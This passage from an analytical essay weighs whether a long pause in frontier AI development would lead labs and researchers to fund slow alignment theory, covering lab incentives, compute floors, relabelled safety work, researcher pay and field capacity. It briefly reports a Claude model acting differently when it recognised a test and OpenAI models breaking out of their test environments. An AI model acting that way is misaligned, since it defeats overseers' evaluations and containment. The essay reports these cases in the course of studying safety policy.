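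Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier, before either lab's slowdown. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes how the team stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models and began to judge its methods by measurable tasks that stand in for a safety goal. One example behind the change came from Lindsey's team, which wanted to stop a Claude model from behaving differently when it recognised a test. Simple adjustments to the model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team says that the practical approach has already proved more promising.

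Since DeepMind moved first, a slowdown is unlikely to be the main cause of the trend. But the trend continued during one, despite some good news for the ambitious side. In October, other researchers claimed that most individual neurons have a single meaning after all, so people could label them one by one. Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, thought the first reactions had exaggerated the claim but still called it excellent news that made the task look substantially easier. Less than two months later, Anthropic's team prioritized quicker work.

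The 18-month limit is stronger evidence about slow agendas than the reassignments are, because it is much longer than a six-week delay. Anthropic's team was planning well beyond January and still preferred work that would produce results sooner. But such a limit also makes most sense for people who expect very capable AI soon. A long halt would remove that reason to hurry, though the ambitious work would be just as difficult.

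No frontier lab appears to have expanded its theoretical alignment research between August and early December 2026. A lab could hire two or three theorists without making the news, so small increases are possible. Two people returned to ARC in 2026, but ARC is outside the labs, so their moves are not evidence of what the slowing labs chose to do.

### The 2023 promise of computing power

In 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team for longer-term alignment research and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured. This was a voluntary version of a compute floor, a rule that a lab must devote at least a set share of its computing power to a given use. The team studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people, which did not exist yet, though its work was not purely theoretical.

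The team lasted less than a year. One of its two leaders, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024 and complained that the team had been "struggling for compute" despite the promise, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He also said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then closed the team and said its research groups would take over the work. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) adds that Google and Meta had also spread their safety staff across other teams. The companies argued that safety work benefits from happening throughout a company, while critics replied that a separate team can better protect its resources.

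OpenAI broke up two more teams concerned with long-term issues before its first pause. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports the second closure. Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* describes that team as an apparent successor to the superalignment team, although its official purpose was to promote the company's mission.

| OpenAI team | Closed | What happened to its work or staff |
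|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | Research teams took over the work |
| Mission alignment | Early 2026 | Its seven employees moved to other teams |
| Preparedness | End of July 2026 | Senior staff in separate teams took over areas such as biological and cyber risk |

When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covered, roon joked that the company had achieved superalignment. But the earlier superalignment percentage was a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured, meant for research on future systems, while the monitoring percentage is the extra computing power needed to run current models. OpenAI had a direct reason to use that extra computing power, because it needed the monitoring to train and test its next models safely.

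OpenAI was not slowing down when it broke its promise, so the case can't show what a slowdown would do to such a budget. But product teams kept working through the 2026 pauses, and unless a slowdown limits them too, they will keep competing with long-term research for the same chips.

### From weeks to years

A lab that stops until its safeguards are good enough will assign its staff to work on them. OpenAI wanted better security and more evidence of alignment before it started its largest run, and Anthropic has to satisfy Amodei by January. A new theorem about agents would not have helped with either. A lab that valued theory highly would have moved its staff in much the same way, so the reassignments are very weak evidence of how much Anthropic or OpenAI values theory.

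Neither company planned to stay slow for long. Altman said in August that OpenAI still expected to ship "great new models soon", and that the slowdown would affect later releases. By early September, Pachocki was discussing GPT-6 Astra as the company's latest model. A capabilities researcher who expects to return to a training run within weeks can use the time to fix security flaws, but would barely have started learning agent foundations by then.

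The work the labs chose also served their own interests. Mowshowitz quotes Joshua Saxe, who saw OpenAI's pause as self-interested, since models that regularly break out of their test environments are a security risk and a legal liability. Mowshowitz gives the company more credit than that but agrees that too little investment in alignment had begun to hurt its business. A lab gains much more, and much sooner, from preventing the next break-in than from theory meant for systems that don't exist yet, though a long pause might change that.

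The 2026 slowdowns are therefore a fair guide to the next lab delay of a few weeks. The interpretability team's 18-month horizon is probably a better guide to coordinated pacing over a year or two, and nothing the labs did in 2026 comes close to testing a ten-year halt. Anthropic will provide a little more evidence when it resumes pre-training. If most of the reassigned staff then return to their old teams, their move to safety will have lasted only as long as the delay.

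## Would a longer pause give labs a reason to pay for theory?

If governments stopped frontier labs from training stronger models for several years, capabilities researchers could no longer expect to return to a training run within weeks, so they would have time to learn something new. But the labs would still be companies with models to sell, and they would have a strong commercial reason to pay for theory only if ending the pause required it.

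### Selling the models they already have

A paused lab could sell more access to its existing models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of the year, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. Anthropic also told investors that customers wanted more computing power than it had. A pause would therefore free many chips that Anthropic could use to meet this demand. Serving customers is profitable, since Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving them.

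Anthropic would also need the money. It has signed contracts for roughly $800 billion of computing power. Once the suppliers deliver, the five largest would cost about $103 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue in spring 2026. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that Anthropic must pay for the contracts it can't cancel whether or not it uses the chips, while many of its customers can cut their spending at any time. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the commitments. A lab in this position would want its best engineers to make existing models cheaper to run and more useful to customers.

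Some critics think the leading labs would benefit from a pause. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) argues that it would let overstretched labs put profits ahead of progress, and that costly safety standards could keep smaller rivals from catching up. If so, a leading lab might not mind a longer pause, and would have little reason to fund research that could end it.

How secure the leading labs would be during a pause depends on who else has to stop. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese labs six to seven months behind American ones, or 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American advances. If only the United States halted, its labs could lose their lead after about a year, although ChinaTalk doubts that all their lost revenue would go to Chinese labs. A global pause would protect American labs from being overtaken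 in this way.

Shareholders are another source of pressure. In the forum discussion of *some thoughts on what would make me endorse an agi lab*, several people expect a paused lab's share price to fall, because investors have already paid for advances that would no longer come. Anthropic's filing supports this expectation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic's founders hold enough votes to overrule disappointed shareholders and could pay for theory if they wanted to. But Amodei, one of the founders, has little reason to, because he is confident in careful work on current models.

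### What to do with the capabilities researchers

Capabilities researchers might not need new work if the pause covered only large training runs. They could spend a long pause looking for better algorithms and preparing training data, and the lab could use the results as soon as the pause ended. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay, during which other research continues, will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

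Labs could also move to specialised systems, such as AI for predicting protein shapes or driving cars. The forum participant who suggests this admits that such work might supply pieces of more general systems. It would still appeal to labs because it brings in revenue and keeps researchers in practice.

If the pause banned all of this, the lab would have to either pay its researchers to wait or let them go. A rich lab could afford to keep them. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and investments at the end of June and earned more than $1 billion in interest in six months. If it kept 1,000 researchers at $1 million a year each (both illustrative figures), they would cost about half of what it earns in interest. It could then restart as soon as the pause ended. A lab that had dismissed its team might need months to rebuild it and could lose its lead in that time.

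One forum commenter imagines the opposite choice, in which a lab fires three quarters of its staff and earns its revenue by running open models for customers. This would make sense for a lab that expected a very long pause or could not pay for its computing contracts.

Moving capabilities researchers to safety work is better for a lab than leaving them idle, because good researchers with nothing to do tend to find other jobs. But an engineer who spends three years on agent foundations will miss three years of changes in the lab's code and methods, while one who works on improving alignment training will stay in practice at training models. So a lab that uses safety work to keep its capabilities team will prefer near-term projects, even if the pause is long enough for theory.

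### What would end the pause

A lab could just wait out a pause with a fixed end date, but if the pause ended only when labs met some condition, they would have a reason to pay for whatever would satisfy it.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, proposes requiring labs to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on how well people can monitor a model. Under that rule, a good monitoring researcher could help a lab get permission to train its next model sooner, but a mathematician studying how an AI passes its goals to a successor could not, even if that work might be valuable later.

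MIRI's proposed halt would be harder to end, because researchers would first need justified confidence that they could proceed safely. Suppose regulators took this to mean that nobody may train a stronger model until someone can explain why an alignment method will keep working as AI becomes more capable. Theory could then be worth a lot of money. If ending the pause a year early were worth $10 billion to a lab, a research programme with a 1% chance of achieving this would be worth $100 million. Even a chance of one in 10,000 would be worth $1 million, more than twice what Kosoy's group spent in a year.

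Regulators would have to decide what counts as an explanation, and reasonable answers can differ widely, as the forum discussion shows. One participant wants to use a pause to find safety methods that will hold for arbitrarily strong models, or at least a good reason to believe that regular upkeep will never fail. Research that requires access to the latest models doesn't meet this standard. Another participant replies that if a method has a 25% chance of failing with each new generation of AI, researchers have to check it on each generation. At that rate, the method would have only a 0.75⁴, or about 32%, chance of surviving four generations. The first participant could take this as a reason to finish the theory before anyone restarts, and the second as a reason to restart in small steps and test each one. If regulators agreed with the second, labs would again benefit more from testing than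 from theory.

Even under the stricter condition, each lab would prefer that another did the work. If one lab's theory ended the pause for everybody, its rivals would gain as much as it did and pay nothing. Labs could share the cost to avoid this. Regulators could also license labs individually, which would reward the lab that understood its own methods best but give it a reason to keep its theory secret.

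A lab might also find it easier to get the condition relaxed than to satisfy it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, warns that companies will press risk assessors to accept that their AIs are safe, and that it is hard to build an institution that can resist them. A condition that depends on scientific understanding would be especially vulnerable to this pressure, because the science does not exist yet and nobody can specify in advance how to test for it.

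### Not knowing when the pause will end

Slow work becomes less attractive if the pause might end before the work is finished. Suppose there is a 30% chance each year that the pause ends. It then has a 70% chance of lasting one year, and it lasts five years with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The odds are much better if the yearly chance of ending is lower:

| Chance of ending each year | Lasts 1 year | Lasts 2 years | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years |
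|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 49% | 17% | 3% |
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 5% | 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% |

Suppose a lab has to choose between a one-year project and a five-year project, and expects to call its researchers back to capabilities work when the pause ends. In the first row of the table, the five-year project is about a quarter as likely to be finished, so it would need to be worth about four times as much to be an equally good bet. In the last row, it would need to be worth only about 1.2 times as much. These figures somewhat exaggerate the longer project's disadvantage, because an unfinished theory can still be useful to whoever continues it.

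The length a lab expects at the start therefore matters more than how long the pause actually lasts. If governments began with a six-month pause and renewed it 19 times, for six months each time, researchers would have ten years, but a lab could never count on more than six months at a time. The same uncertainty gives the lab a reason to keep its capabilities team together, because each year there would be a fair chance of needing it again.

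A pause in one country is particularly hard to plan around. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States acting alone could gain at most a year or so, and would want it to speed up again if China were about to take the lead. An American lab would have to guess how fast its Chinese rivals were moving before it could decide whether to start a five-year project. A treaty that included China would remove much of this uncertainty if the labs expected it to hold.

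Requiring the theory to exist before the pause could end would also help here, because a slow project could then finish before development restarted. The lab would still have to worry that politicians might lose patience and drop the condition.

### Making labs pay

Governments could instead require labs to put resources into safety. The AI Futures Project describes four ways to pace American AI and recommends starting with the simplest and moving towards those that are harder to run well.

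| Option | Example of the rule | Likely effect on theory |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to serving customers | Theorists can work on paper, but have no chips for experiments |
| Compute floors | At least 70% goes to customers and 25% to published safety research | Helps theorists who can use a lot of computing power |
| Older models for AI research | Labs may use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | No direct help |
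| Limit on risk | Each company must keep existential risk below 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors | Rewards work that reduces risk soon |

The strictest version of the first option would require labs to use all their computing power for customers. Safety researchers could not run experiments either, and pen-and-paper theory would be among the few kinds of safety research to continue as before. The AI Futures Project regards this option as a stopgap and would like to allow safety research if regulators can distinguish it from capabilities research. It prefers the limit on risk in principle, but concedes that such a limit may not give labs enough reason to do long-run safety research.

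The compute floors would do the most for safety research as a whole. The example figures would leave only 5% of a lab's computing power for capabilities research. Anthropic would have to raise the share for customers from at most 27% to 70%, which would suit a company with more demand than it can serve. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) assumes that an unregulated lab gives 5% to safety research, so a 25% floor would multiply the safety share by five. The AI Futures Project would start the floor at about 5%, so that little would be lost if a lab used all of that compute for capabilities, and would raise it once the rule seemed to work.

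At the rate Anthropic spent on computing in early 2026, a 25% floor would be worth about $4.5 billion a year. But it would come as computing power, which a theory group can't use to pay another mathematician. Hiring 50 theorists would also barely help a lab meet its floor, since they would use almost no chips. Experiments that involve a lot of training would help it get there much faster.

Some of those experiments could serve long-term understanding. A small example comes from the forum post that began the discussion. When asked to name their favourite animal in one word, models from most labs nearly always answer "octopus", and nobody has a general theory that explains why. To find out, researchers could save a model at many points during training, restart from each point with slightly different methods, and see when the answer changes. They could then do the same for lying or resisting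 shutdown, hoping to predict a model's behaviour from its training. This would take many training runs, so a compute floor would suit it well.

A compute floor could also help more abstract theory if AIs did much of the research. A lab could fill part of its quota by running thousands of AI mathematicians on ARC's or Kosoy's problems, though people would still have to check the results.

### How a lab could relabel its work

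If labs had to do a minimum amount of safety research, they would have a reason to label other work as safety research. The line between safety and capabilities research is already blurry. Training on human ratings, for instance, made chatbots both less harmful and more useful, so a lab could honestly call it either one. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two and doubts that a regulator could separate them, because labs know much more about their own work than a regulator would.

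It addresses this by requiring labs to publish the results and code from their work with the safety share. A lab that used these chips for capabilities research would pay the full cost and give its competitors the benefits. Labs could withhold code that would reveal how a model is built, and outside auditors with access to the original records could approve further exceptions. Labs could also meet the requirement by donating computing power to outside safety nonprofits.

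A lab that does not want its best methods to leak through publication may keep them out of its safety experiments, which would then be less informative about its real models. Theory mostly avoids this problem, since a lab can publish a theorem about agents in general without revealing how it trains its own. If labs had to publish all their safety research, theory would be among the least damaging kinds to share.

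However, published research is not necessarily good. A lab could meet its quota with huge, dull experiments that nobody wanted to copy. It could also try to cheat on the customer share, for example by having an outside company generate training data with its models and then buying the data. The AI Futures Project would ban labs from buying such data or training on their customers' activity. It would also place auditors inside the companies with much the same access as employees.

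Another proposal, from a commenter on the forum post, is that any lab planning for a pause should be able to put more than half of its computing power into safety during the pause and move more than half of its capabilities researchers to "meaningful safety projects". A lab nearing its own criteria for pausing would raise its safety share to over 10% and start planning every day, because a jump from 2% to 50% would be chaotic and waste effort.

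A rule about staff could do more for theory than a rule about computing power. At a lab with 1,000 capabilities researchers, more than 500 would have to move to alignment, and if only 2% of those took up theory, that would be about ten people. Arb Research counted three people working on the whole learning-theoretic agenda. But a lab could instead rename its reinforcement learning team "alignment training" and change little else. An auditor would have to check what people actually worked on, and someone would have to decide what counted as "meaningful" work.

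The proposal is also only a pledge, and labs have weakened pledges before. Critics of Anthropic, in a list Mowshowitz reproduces, complain that the third version of its safety policy dropped its commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Rodriguez (2026) notes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that since 2025 OpenAI's rules have allowed it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI also broke its promise of computing power for its superalignment team within a year, and a promise to move half the capabilities staff would be far more expensive to keep.

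Others doubt that a frontier lab is the right place for the work. They argue that its staff would be accustomed to scaling models up and would know that they could become extremely rich if the pause ended. Their opponents reply that the same staff have the most talent and experience for urgent safety problems. That experience is mostly with current models, so it better supports keeping near-term safety work in the labs than keeping theory there.

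Requiring labs to give money to outside groups would be a simpler way to fund theory. None of the AI Futures Project's four options includes this requirement, although the sums would be small for a lab. A 0.1% levy on Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 would have raised about $16 million, enough to run 40 groups like Kosoy's for a year.

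## Would researchers switch to theory, stay in their specialty or leave?

Labs and governments can fund theory, but researchers also have to want the jobs. The most likely candidates are capabilities engineers at the labs, safety researchers who run experiments on models, and mathematicians who work outside AI. Each group would give up something different by moving to a slow agenda.

| | Capabilities engineer | Empirical safety researcher | Mathematician outside AI |
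|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Large cut | Large cut from a lab salary, smaller from a non-profit one | Little change, possibly a rise |
| Useful skills | Programming, knowledge of how training works | Much the same, plus knowledge of how models misbehave | Proving theorems, finding good definitions |
| Likely gaps | Advanced mathematics | Advanced mathematics | Knowledge of AI and of what could make it safe |
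| Standing | Loses influence over frontier models | May seem to abandon urgent problems | Colleagues may not recognise the new field |
| Wait to learn whether the work is any good | Days now, years in theory | Months now, years in theory | Often years in both |

### Pay, access and feedback

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* puts median salaries for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics between $80,000 and $124,000. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. The gap is wider for the people who build the models. Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten says in *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* that good AI researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each, though a company doesn't have to pay them the full amount.

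Theory groups can offer much less pay. Even if Kosoy's two-person group spent its whole yearly budget on pay, each member would get only about $200,000. That could be a raise for a mathematics professor, but a senior engineer at Anthropic would give up most of their income.

Engineers have a strong reason to stay at a company until their shares vest (become theirs to keep). After that, selling the shares could pay for many years of unfashionable research. Anthropic's move to the stock market in November 2026 might therefore keep people there at first and later free some of them to work on whatever they like.

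Transformer suggests that access to the frontier may tempt experts even more than money does. Three prominent economists and two philosophy professors had recently left universities for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Agent foundations also needs philosophers, so it competes with the labs for them. A pause would weaken the labs' advantage somewhat, because their best models would stop improving and outsiders might already have used them for a year or two.

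Researchers may find the wait for results harder to accept than the pay. An engineer can train a small model overnight and see whether a change helped, while a theorist may spend years on a definition without learning whether it fits any AI that people will build. ARC may learn within a year if its central bet is failing, so an experimental researcher should find it easier to join than most slow agendas.

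Mathematicians are used to waiting a long time for results, and AI is changing what they would give up by switching to alignment theory. In September OpenAI briefed reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models, as Nolan (2026) mentions in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. A mathematician who expects AIs to take over proving theorems might prefer a field where the hard part is deciding what to prove, as it is in much of agent foundations.

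### The price of a new topic

Economists have tried to measure how much money it takes to make scientists change direction. The best-known estimate comes from *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), which studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. NIH scientists usually propose their own projects, but the agency also sets aside $2–3 million at a time for narrow topics, such as brain tumours in children. Its staff often choose topics that scientists have neglected, so this funding is a reasonable comparison for funding slow alignment agendas.

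Myers scored how similar each of 453 funding calls from 2006 to 2009 was to the earlier publications of scientists who might apply. If scientists apply to a less familiar call only when it offers more money, the extra amount measures the compensation they need to change topic.

The NIH would have to quadruple the funding a scientist could expect from a project to make one that is one standard deviation less similar to their past work as attractive as a more similar one. An early version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is also a small step. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. For that scientist, one standard deviation is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and testing a vaccine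 against the monkey relative of HIV.

Researchers' familiarity with a topic affected whether they applied for funding far more than the amount of money did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the 1% of researchers closest to a topic affected applications about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. If alignment is similar, a new fund for the learning-theoretic agenda would attract a few specialists in learning theory and hardly anyone else.

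The changes also did not last. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more, and their work was closer to the topic of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. A programme that needs 20 years could not rely on one round of grants to keep its recruits.

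The same article estimates that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million in research funding, not salary, to change their research by 30%. That would pay for Kosoy's group for ten years, but a biomedical laboratory has costs that theorists don't. A single piece of equipment often costs more than $100,000, while somebody who takes up agent foundations mainly needs time to read and think. Myers also attributes part of the difficulty of switching to specialised knowledge, personal taste and social ties, which would still hold people back.

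The NIH scientists could carry on with their old topics if they ignored a call, whereas a strict pause might leave a capabilities engineer with no old job to go back to, so the engineer would need less persuading. But moving from reinforcement learning to agent foundations is a much larger change than moving from one monkey vaccine to another, and we can learn little about a change of that size from Myers's estimates.

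Redirecting scientists is expensive, but Myers found signs that the targeted calls attracted more productive ones, which may more than make up for the extra cost. He knew of no grant meant simply to let a scientist change a laboratory's focus, because funders almost always want new results for their money. Paying an engineer a year's salary to learn the mathematics would fill this gap, if there were [somebody to supervise them](#).

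Job security affects the decision too. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered a nationally representative sample of American academics hypothetical grants with randomly chosen features and asked how each would affect their research. Longer grants made them more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Longer and larger grants both made researchers less concerned with speed. Real behaviour may differ, but these answers suggest that a tenured mathematician would respond best to a long slowdown. A postdoctoral researcher offered a five-year grant would still have to find a job afterwards.

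### The pivot penalty

Researchers who switch will probably do less influential work for a while. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* that the further researchers' new papers and patents moved from their earlier work, the less impact the new work had. This penalty appeared across fields, career stages, funding arrangements and levels of productivity, and it has been growing.

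The penalty also appeared during the COVID-19 pandemic, a useful comparison with an AI slowdown. Scientists had an urgent reason to change topic and their results were in high demand, but those whose earlier work was further from the new topic still had less impact. If hundreds of engineers turned to alignment theory in the first year of a pause, much of what they wrote would probably be poor.

The pivot penalty may not measure what matters for a slow agenda. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) praises the study's data and breadth but raises several concerns, including that the study may pay too little attention to the benefits of pivoting and that the timing of rewards might explain some of the result. The concern about timing is especially relevant to theory. A paper on self-modifying AI might attract little notice for ten years and then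 become important when somebody builds such a system, but a researcher looking for their next job can't wait that long.

The penalty is also an average across fields, most of which already have plenty of researchers. The learning-theoretic agenda has three. If that agenda is worth pursuing, a fourth researcher working at half their usual effectiveness could add more there than they would as the 501st person adjusting models through training.

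The easiest researchers to recruit are those whose expertise is already close to the work. ARC's search for ways to predict a network's behaviour should suit people who know both probability and machine learning, and a theorist of online learning could understand Kosoy's problems fairly quickly. Two of the few known moves into slow theory in 2026 were by people returning to ARC, who didn't have to change fields.

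### Other places to go

Researchers who leave a frontier lab have many alternatives to theory, and some are much closer to their old jobs. Alberto, in *The Singularity Paradox*, points out that the news mostly follows people who move from one AI company to another. Combining his examples with the resignations of 2026 gives a short list of known destinations:

| Researcher | Left | Next step |
|---|---|---|
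| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI | Founded an AI start-up |
| Mira Murati | OpenAI | Founded an AI start-up |
| Andrej Karpathy | OpenAI | Joined Anthropic |
| Dylan Scandinaro | Anthropic | Joined OpenAI |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | Writing and the study of poetry |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic | Joined METR, which evaluates AI systems |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | Left the AI industry |

None of the seven moved to a slow agenda, not even Sutskever, who had helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team. The list is small and favours famous people. Alberto says many others leave the industry for good without anyone writing about it, and a few of them may have taken up theory.

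If a pause covered every frontier lab, researchers could not train a better model by joining a rival. Start-ups that build products on existing models and companies that use AI in medicine or manufacturing would become more attractive. Finance is another plausible destination, since trading firms want the same programming and mathematics skills and can pay well. All of these offer quicker feedback than agent foundations.

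Some engineers might instead continue capabilities research somewhere less visible. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* records an August 2026 conversation with antra, a main contributor at the research group Anima Labs. Antra argues that better architectures and training methods get little commercial research outside the frontier labs because investors expect those labs to find them first. The work doesn't need much computing power, but competing with the frontier labs is unprofitable. It might become profitable if a pause held those labs back. Antra adds that a huge amount of computing power already goes untracked, and that the threat of regulation would scatter it across grey and black markets.

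How far this would happen depends on the rules. If the labs could keep working on algorithms during the pause, outsiders would still expect to lose to them. A ban on such research at the frontier labs, with no checks on anyone else, would give engineers a motive and an opportunity to do it elsewhere. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict everyone's research, but engineers could still use the small groups of chips it leaves unmonitored.

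Researchers working in secret could not publish their work or openly raise money for it. Antra answers that AI, unlike a weapon, benefits its owner even when used covertly. That is a better reason for a government or company to hire researchers than for researchers to accept, although a high enough salary could persuade them. Antra doubts that any limit on training could last more than three or four years before somebody broke it.

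These are opinions from an informal chat, without data on how many people would defect. They made the interviewer, who had favoured a pause, more wary of one. The interviewer had hoped that a pause would produce many small start-ups, and imagined some of them working on alignment. Even those would need something to show investors within a few years, which would be much easier with monitoring tools than with a theory of agency.

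### People who left because of the risk

Money doesn't always decide whether researchers stay. Jacob Coxon researched how to train AI models for three years, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before he resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He left about two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest, according to Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*. Nolan reports that the company was then preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* that Coxon later pledged to donate his equity.

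A capabilities researcher who will give up that much over safety looks like an ideal recruit for a slow agenda, but BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Coxon decided to leave the industry.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for work that could affect the labs quickly. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he explains that a company could lose control of its AI without the public knowing. He joined METR to show that independent checks are possible. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin similarly calls for more staff, journalists and advocates to hold the labs to account. People who want to reduce the risk therefore have a growing choice of jobs outside the labs that don't require retraining as mathematicians.

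Two earlier resignations, in February, had even less to do with theory. Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of safeguards research, wrote that the world was "in peril" and left to write and study poetry, according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026). Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that Zoë Hitzig also resigned, from OpenAI, but her main complaint was about advertising in ChatGPT, which alignment theory would not address.

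Fear of AI might not lead people to slow agendas, because those who fear it enough to resign usually expect the danger soon. Coxon said the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Benton thinks agents smarter than any human may arrive within a couple of years. Someone with those expectations has little reason to start a 20-year research programme. A long, credible slowdown would give them a reason to, though it might also calm the fear that made them willing to give up pay.

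Most worried employees have stayed. In July, 1,224 people at frontier labs signed a letter asking the US government to support the development of tools for pacing AI, and the number later passed 1,300. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz takes this as evidence that many of them are terrified of how fast things may go. But signing a letter that both OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed is much easier than changing careers, so the signatures are weak evidence of what the signers would give up.

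Some who stayed also say openly that current methods are inadequate. Nolan quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. Nolan also quotes Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, as saying that researchers can only nudge AIs towards better behaviour. These are good reasons to want new theory, but neither concluded that he should leave to work on it.

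### Should worried researchers quit?

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, thinks safety-minded staff should leave the frontier labs. Bengio (2026) concedes that the labs offer far more information and resources than outsiders have. But he argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

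His alternative is LawZero, a Montreal non-profit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work in October 2026. LawZero may be the easiest way for capabilities engineers to work on a different approach to safety, because it builds AI systems and can use the skills they already have. For the same reason, it could hire many people who might otherwise have tried pure theory.

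Bengio also changed direction successfully. He had worked on deep learning for decades and turned to reducing its risks after ChatGPT came out. Few researchers would have his reputation and job security when making the same change.

Scott Alexander objects to the view that worried employees should quit even if they work on alignment, and even if their company is better than its rivals. He calls this view SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". In Mowshowitz's summary of the objection, a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so much of the hope lies in companies managing to align AI without one. That requires companies with many employees who take alignment seriously, and if those employees leave, the race will continue without them.

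Whether researchers should stay or leave depends largely on how likely the companies are to succeed. Alexander thinks a really good version of the plan without a pause would have a better than 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks it is wild to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz is uncertain about the odds but thinks resignations raise awareness and make a pause more likely. He also rejects the argument that it is fine to build something dangerous because someone else would build it anyway.

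Alexander's hope for the companies depends on practical stopgaps that hold until AIs can do the alignment research themselves, so employees who stay for his reasons will mostly do near-term safety work. But he objects specifically to leaving while others race. During a global pause that everyone expected to last, a theorist who left Anthropic would not be leaving the next model to someone less careful, so this reason to stay would be much weaker.

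Employees could also stay and bargain together. Alexander reports that a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already helps people organise. He thinks a dozen top researchers could make their company negotiate by threatening to walk out, because it could not easily replace them. Even a small group that wanted a theory team might get one this way. However, the demands Alexander suggests are protection for whistleblowers, auditing requirements, staffing for safety teams and limits on the automation of AI research. Of these, only the staffing demand could easily include more theorists.

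## Could the field train and supervise a large number of newcomers?

If a long slowdown persuaded several hundred people to take up slow agendas, they would need experienced researchers to teach them, problems to work on and, eventually, jobs. A field's absorptive capacity is the number of newcomers it can provide with these things in a given time. Many people already apply, but the slow agendas probably have room for only a few dozen newcomers at a time.

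### The size of the field

When OpenAI introduced GPT-1 in 2018, roughly 100 people were working full-time on catastrophic risks from AI, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*. By 2025 there were about six times as many, an average growth rate of 29% a year.

Safety staff inside the labs are harder to count. In early 2026, the data firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and other public sources, and found 373 people working full-time on safety at four frontier labs, out of more than 11,000 employees. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that three of the labs said this was too low but would not give their own figures. Glass.ai counted 119 at Anthropic. If that was roughly right, the 150 or so people Anthropic reassigned in November may have more than doubled its safety staff.

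Few of these people work on slow agendas. Arb Research's staff estimates for eight theoretical agendas, including the learning-theoretic agenda and ARC's, total 14 to 73 full-time researchers, or 2–12% of a field of 600. Programmes for mathematically guaranteed safety add another 10 to 100. The ranges are wide because Arb spent only about two hours on each entry, and some people work on more than one agenda.

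Applicants are much easier to find. MATS, a fellowship based mainly in Berkeley and London, places about 120 newcomers with about 100 mentors in each cohort. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the figures for summer 2026:

| | Applied | Reached the mentors | Ranked by at least one mentor | Offered a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
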